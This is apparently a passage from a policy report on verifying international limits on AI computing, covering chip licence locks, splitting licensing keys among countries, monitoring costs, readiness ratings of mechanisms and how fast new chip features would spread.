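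The 2025 talk explains best how this might work. At start-up, the chip would check its licence against a trusted timer, and it would not run if the licence had expired. The owner would renew the licence about every six months. Foster also wants owners of large groups of chips to report what they do with them, and would use renewal as leverage over a company that stopped reporting. The plan thus deliberately links reporting to disabling, although proponents offer to keep the two functions separate.

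It also has technical gaps. The smuggled chips in the earlier example would need about 87 days for a 10^26 FLOP training run, so chips diverted just after a six-month licence was renewed could complete the run three months before the licence expired. A chip that checks its licence only at start-up could also keep running after the licence expired, until someone restarted it. Petrie's proposed locks would close this gap by counting operations. Foster acknowledges that NVIDIA's public documents are unclear about whether a debugging mode can bypass the start-up checks.

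Applying the plan only to large clusters would be awkward because each chip checks its own licence. A regulator could renew small owners' licences automatically, but those owners would still depend on the regulator.

#### Who holds the keys

Foster says that other democracies would not accept an American president as the only person who could issue licences. The proposed solution is to give keys to six countries and let any four of them issue a licence together. In general, if a licence needs k signatures out of n, then k countries can issue it and

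n − k + 1

countries can block it. With four out of six, any three can block. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making licences harder to forge also makes them easier to block. An attacker would have to steal four keys to forge a licence, but would only have to destroy three to prevent every renewal. If renewals were spread evenly over six months, half the chips would be unlicensed three months later.

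Engineers can test how easily an attacker could steal those keys or bypass the start-up check, and measure how often the system would mistakenly stop an honest owner's chips. No test can establish which countries should hold the keys, and much of the opposition concerns that choice. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman argues that combining tracking with remote shutdown would transfer enormous power to the United States. Kellerman compares this to European fears about the F-35 fighter jet, which has no kill switch but depends on maintenance, software and intelligence that the United States can withhold.

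Splitting the keys would partly answer this objection. Foster's six countries would be democracies that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, so a country such as the Netherlands could gain a say. China would have no say, and neither would a country such as Malaysia that only hosts data centres. Countries without keys would have a reason to buy or make chips outside the system.

The method also fails between equal rivals. Suppose two blocs hold three keys each. If a licence needs three signatures, each bloc can license its own chips and neither can restrain the other. If it needs four, either bloc can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. Giving a seventh key to a neutral country lets that country decide every dispute.

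Baker and colleagues describe an alternative that gives the verifier "visibility but not veto power". The prover's own chips would issue the licences, with backups in secure storage in case of sabotage, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them. If a state had declared 100,000 chips but issued 110,000 licences, the verifier would know that 10,000 chips were undeclared. The verifier could not switch those chips off, so governments would decide on any response.

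## What verification would cost and how soon it could work

Who controls the chips matters only if somebody can build and pay for the monitoring equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks between states are feasible, how soon they could be ready and what they would cost. The most optimistic estimate was that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic was that it can't be done at all.

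People who disagree only about prices don't end up that far apart. The board doesn't break the estimates down, but the conditions it sets for such checks suggest which assumptions drive them:

- What the money covers. Tens of millions of dollars could pay for a design and a prototype, but not for much equipment. If $30 million had to cover the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted, it would come to about $1.50 per chip.
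- Who might attack the device. It is much harder to build hardware that withstands a state's own laboratories than hardware that deters a company.
- Whether an audit can rule out backdoors. The board wants several countries to audit the hardware and software together. An expert who thinks no audit could find a well-hidden Trojan will call the project impossible at any price.
- How many chips need the device. The board expects that on-chip checks would take a few years to develop and reach "a sufficient fraction of the world's compute", and a higher fraction takes longer.

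The optimistic figure is close to the $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple, who both reviewed the board's brief, propose in their IFP essay. But these two leading supporters of the idea allow three years for a prototype alone, so two years to production at scale is probably too optimistic.

### Four kinds of cost

The costs of verification are development, equipment, lost computing speed, staff, and guarded sites. The best-known figure for equipment comes from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which sets a limit of 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally 1%. This limit is a target based on Cankaya's guess at what governments and companies would accept, not an estimate of what the equipment would cost. Cankaya adds that paying far more would be sensible if it prevented a catastrophe.

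An example shows whether outside monitoring could meet the target. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $3 billion, and assume that everything else in it costs another $1 billion. The limits are then $300 million and $30 million. The main items would be:

- Taps on the cables that leave the building. In a separate study of network taps, Cankaya puts these at under 0.01% of the data centre's cost, or $400,000.
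- Drives to store a year of traffic. The pessimistic estimate by Cankaya and colleagues is €22.5 million, and keeping the records for five years would cost five times as much.
- Shielding against radio and other leaks. MIRI's estimate of under 1% of the cluster's price allows up to $30 million.
- Optical taps on traffic inside the building, if the parties want them. At 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost, these would take $8 million to $60 million.

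With one year of records and the highest figure for each item, the total cost is about 2% of the price of the chips without the internal taps and 4% with them. Both totals are within the 10% limit but above the 1% goal. Without the internal taps, storage and shielding make up nearly all of the cost, and more compact records could greatly reduce the storage cost. Internal links that use copper instead of optical fibre would raise the total, because tapping them requires help from a chip vendor and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

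Lost speed can cost more than the equipment. If monitoring slows this data centre by 1%, the owner wastes $30 million worth of chips. Batch-invariant kernels that reduce throughput by 20% would waste $600 million worth, twice the upper limit for equipment. That is why Cankaya's finding that ordinary software already gives repeatable results is so valuable. Memory challenges cost much less, since filling the chips' memory for half an hour each month takes only 0.07% of their time.

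These figures exclude the cost of staff. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people. Suppose each side keeps four posts at a site and each guard costs $100,000 a year. The 40 guards would cost $4 million a year, or 0.13% of the price of 100,000 chips. A site with 1,000 chips might need nearly as many guards, who would cost about 13% of the price of its chips every year. These numbers are only illustrative, but the cost of guarding depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. An agreement that lowers its threshold to cover small sites could therefore quickly become expensive.

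Developers may have to pay for some of this protection anyway. The UN board notes that hardware for verification overlaps with the security that frontier models need against theft and sabotage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that would protect models from the most capable states, and judges that companies can build them today with proven technologies. But those sites only keep outsiders away from the operator's models. A verifier also has to stop the operator from cheating, so developers would save only part of the cost.

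The figures in the table come from different tests and assumptions, so they give only a rough idea of where each approach is expensive.

| Approach | Development | Equipment | Lost speed | People and sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | New imitation software for each generation of chip | 30 to 2,750 server processors for inference, a small data centre for training | From almost nothing to 20% | A guarded facility for the checks |
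| Zero-knowledge proofs | Much faster methods for training | 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 for a daily sample, or 1,000 for a model 100 times larger | Little for answers outside the sample | Few |
| Existing chip security | Cloud customers already pay for most of it | Already in many chips | 1.0–7.5% in one inference test | Protection against physical attack |
| New chips | About $30 million for a prototype | Encryption equal to 0.5–11% of a chip's computing, plus an enclosure | Unknown | Supervised factories and inspections |
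| Outside monitoring | A few engineers for a few months, for a demonstration | About 2–4% of the price of the chips in the example | Little, mainly short delays | Guards and inspectors at every site |

### Which methods are closest to ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, ranks 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. It adapts the *technology readiness levels* that engineers use, which run from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a system in regular operation.

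| Rating | Level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 7–9 | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, location checks by signal delay |
| Requires research | 2–3 | On-chip metering, proofs of training, FlexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that start only if several parties sign, networking limits built into chips |

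Most of the monitoring methods are ready or nearly ready to deploy, and they suit a government that regulates companies on its own territory. Many of the mechanisms a treaty would need are still being researched. Ammann and Dalrymple's programme aims for level 5 or 6, so even success would move FlexHEG up only one row in the table.

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester made the ranking by reading research from 2022 to 2026 and merging overlapping proposals into 20 categories. Each rating reflects the most advanced version described publicly, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings are one person's judgement, made without consulting a panel of experts. Ansari did not assess costs, and acknowledges that secret work by chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further along.

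The gap between what a treaty needs and what exists is smaller than the ranking suggests. Ansari also rates physical inspections and power monitoring as good fits for a treaty, and both are deployable now. States could therefore start by counting chips and visiting data centres, though the strictest audits, which include destructive tests of hardware samples, are not yet feasible. States also can't yet reliably check what a rival's chips have computed.

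The list also leaves out network taps and the recomputation of inference, the two methods at the centre of Cankaya's plan. Some of its evidence is outdated. Trusted execution environments got a low rating partly because they didn't cover several linked AI chips, but NVIDIA's protection now covers up to eight.

Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, well after FlexHEG's 2027 target. Ansari also warns that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. This leverage fades by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

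### How fast a new feature would spread

Four years seems a long time for chips to spread in an industry that is growing so quickly. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates how fast the computing power of newly sold chips is growing. Assume that the world's total capacity doubles at the same rate, that old chips stay in use, and that every new chip has the feature from a certain day. After t months, chips without it hold a share of

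2^(−t/9)

of all capacity. That is half after nine months, a quarter after 18 months and a sixteenth after three years. After four years it is about 2.5%, so the estimate that Ansari cites is reasonable if "widespread enough" means nearly all capacity. If three quarters is enough, 18 months will do.

The result depends heavily on every new chip having the feature. If a fifth of new capacity comes from factories outside the agreement, chips without the feature still make up 40% of capacity after 18 months and 25% after three years, and their share never falls below 20%. Slower growth would also delay the change. If capacity doubled every 18 months, each step would take twice as long.

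Old chips keep their computing power even as their share of the world's capacity falls, so the falling share can be misleading. If a state hid 1% of today's 20.2 million chips and ran them at 40% of a peak 10^15 FLOP per second, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. They could do the same in 2030, when they might be a negligible share of the total. The spread of new chips therefore helps much more with a rule about who leads in AI, which depends on relative capacity, than with a fixed limit on training compute.

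Development time adds to the problem, because the world's capacity would grow fourfold during the 18 months engineers spent designing the feature, and none of the added chips would have it. In four years, capacity would grow about fortyfold. This is a good argument for retrofits, which work on chips that owners have already bought. But Cankaya's goal of installing them within weeks or months assumes that suppliers can quickly make enough parts and that engineers have already solved the open security problems.

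### Political demand and research money

Political interest in slowing AI grew in 2026, but the main proposals give more detail on the goal than on how to check that it is being met. Nolan (2026) reported on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that countries would need to control the pace of automated AI development. The request doesn't mention verification by name, but an international slowdown would depend on it because each country would want evidence that the others had slowed down too.

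Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government could enforce most of this at home through people with legal access to the companies. The waiting period is the hardest part to check because a company has to show that it did not use a model internally for certain work. An evaluator could read the company's usage logs, but would need something like a network tap to know that the logs were complete.

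The United Kingdom plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to an announcement by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026. If governments want technical checks to support a deal that soon, they will have to rely on inspections, chip registers and perhaps early retrofits, because even by the shortest estimate, developing new on-chip features would take until mid-2028.

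Much of the published research on verification comes from non-profits, universities and small companies, including MIRI, Oxford and Amodo. A government funds the team that attacks verification methods at Lucid Computing's test site. *A system overview* attributes slow progress partly to a shortage of people and the lack of a shared plan. Harack and colleagues argue that research now would make later agreements cheaper to verify.

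Ammann and Dalrymple don't expect the market to develop these safeguards, because no company in the industry has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. They suggest a public programme modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency, or a non-profit organisation set up solely for this task. They are asking for $30 million, about the price of 1,000 AI chips, but have not been granted it.
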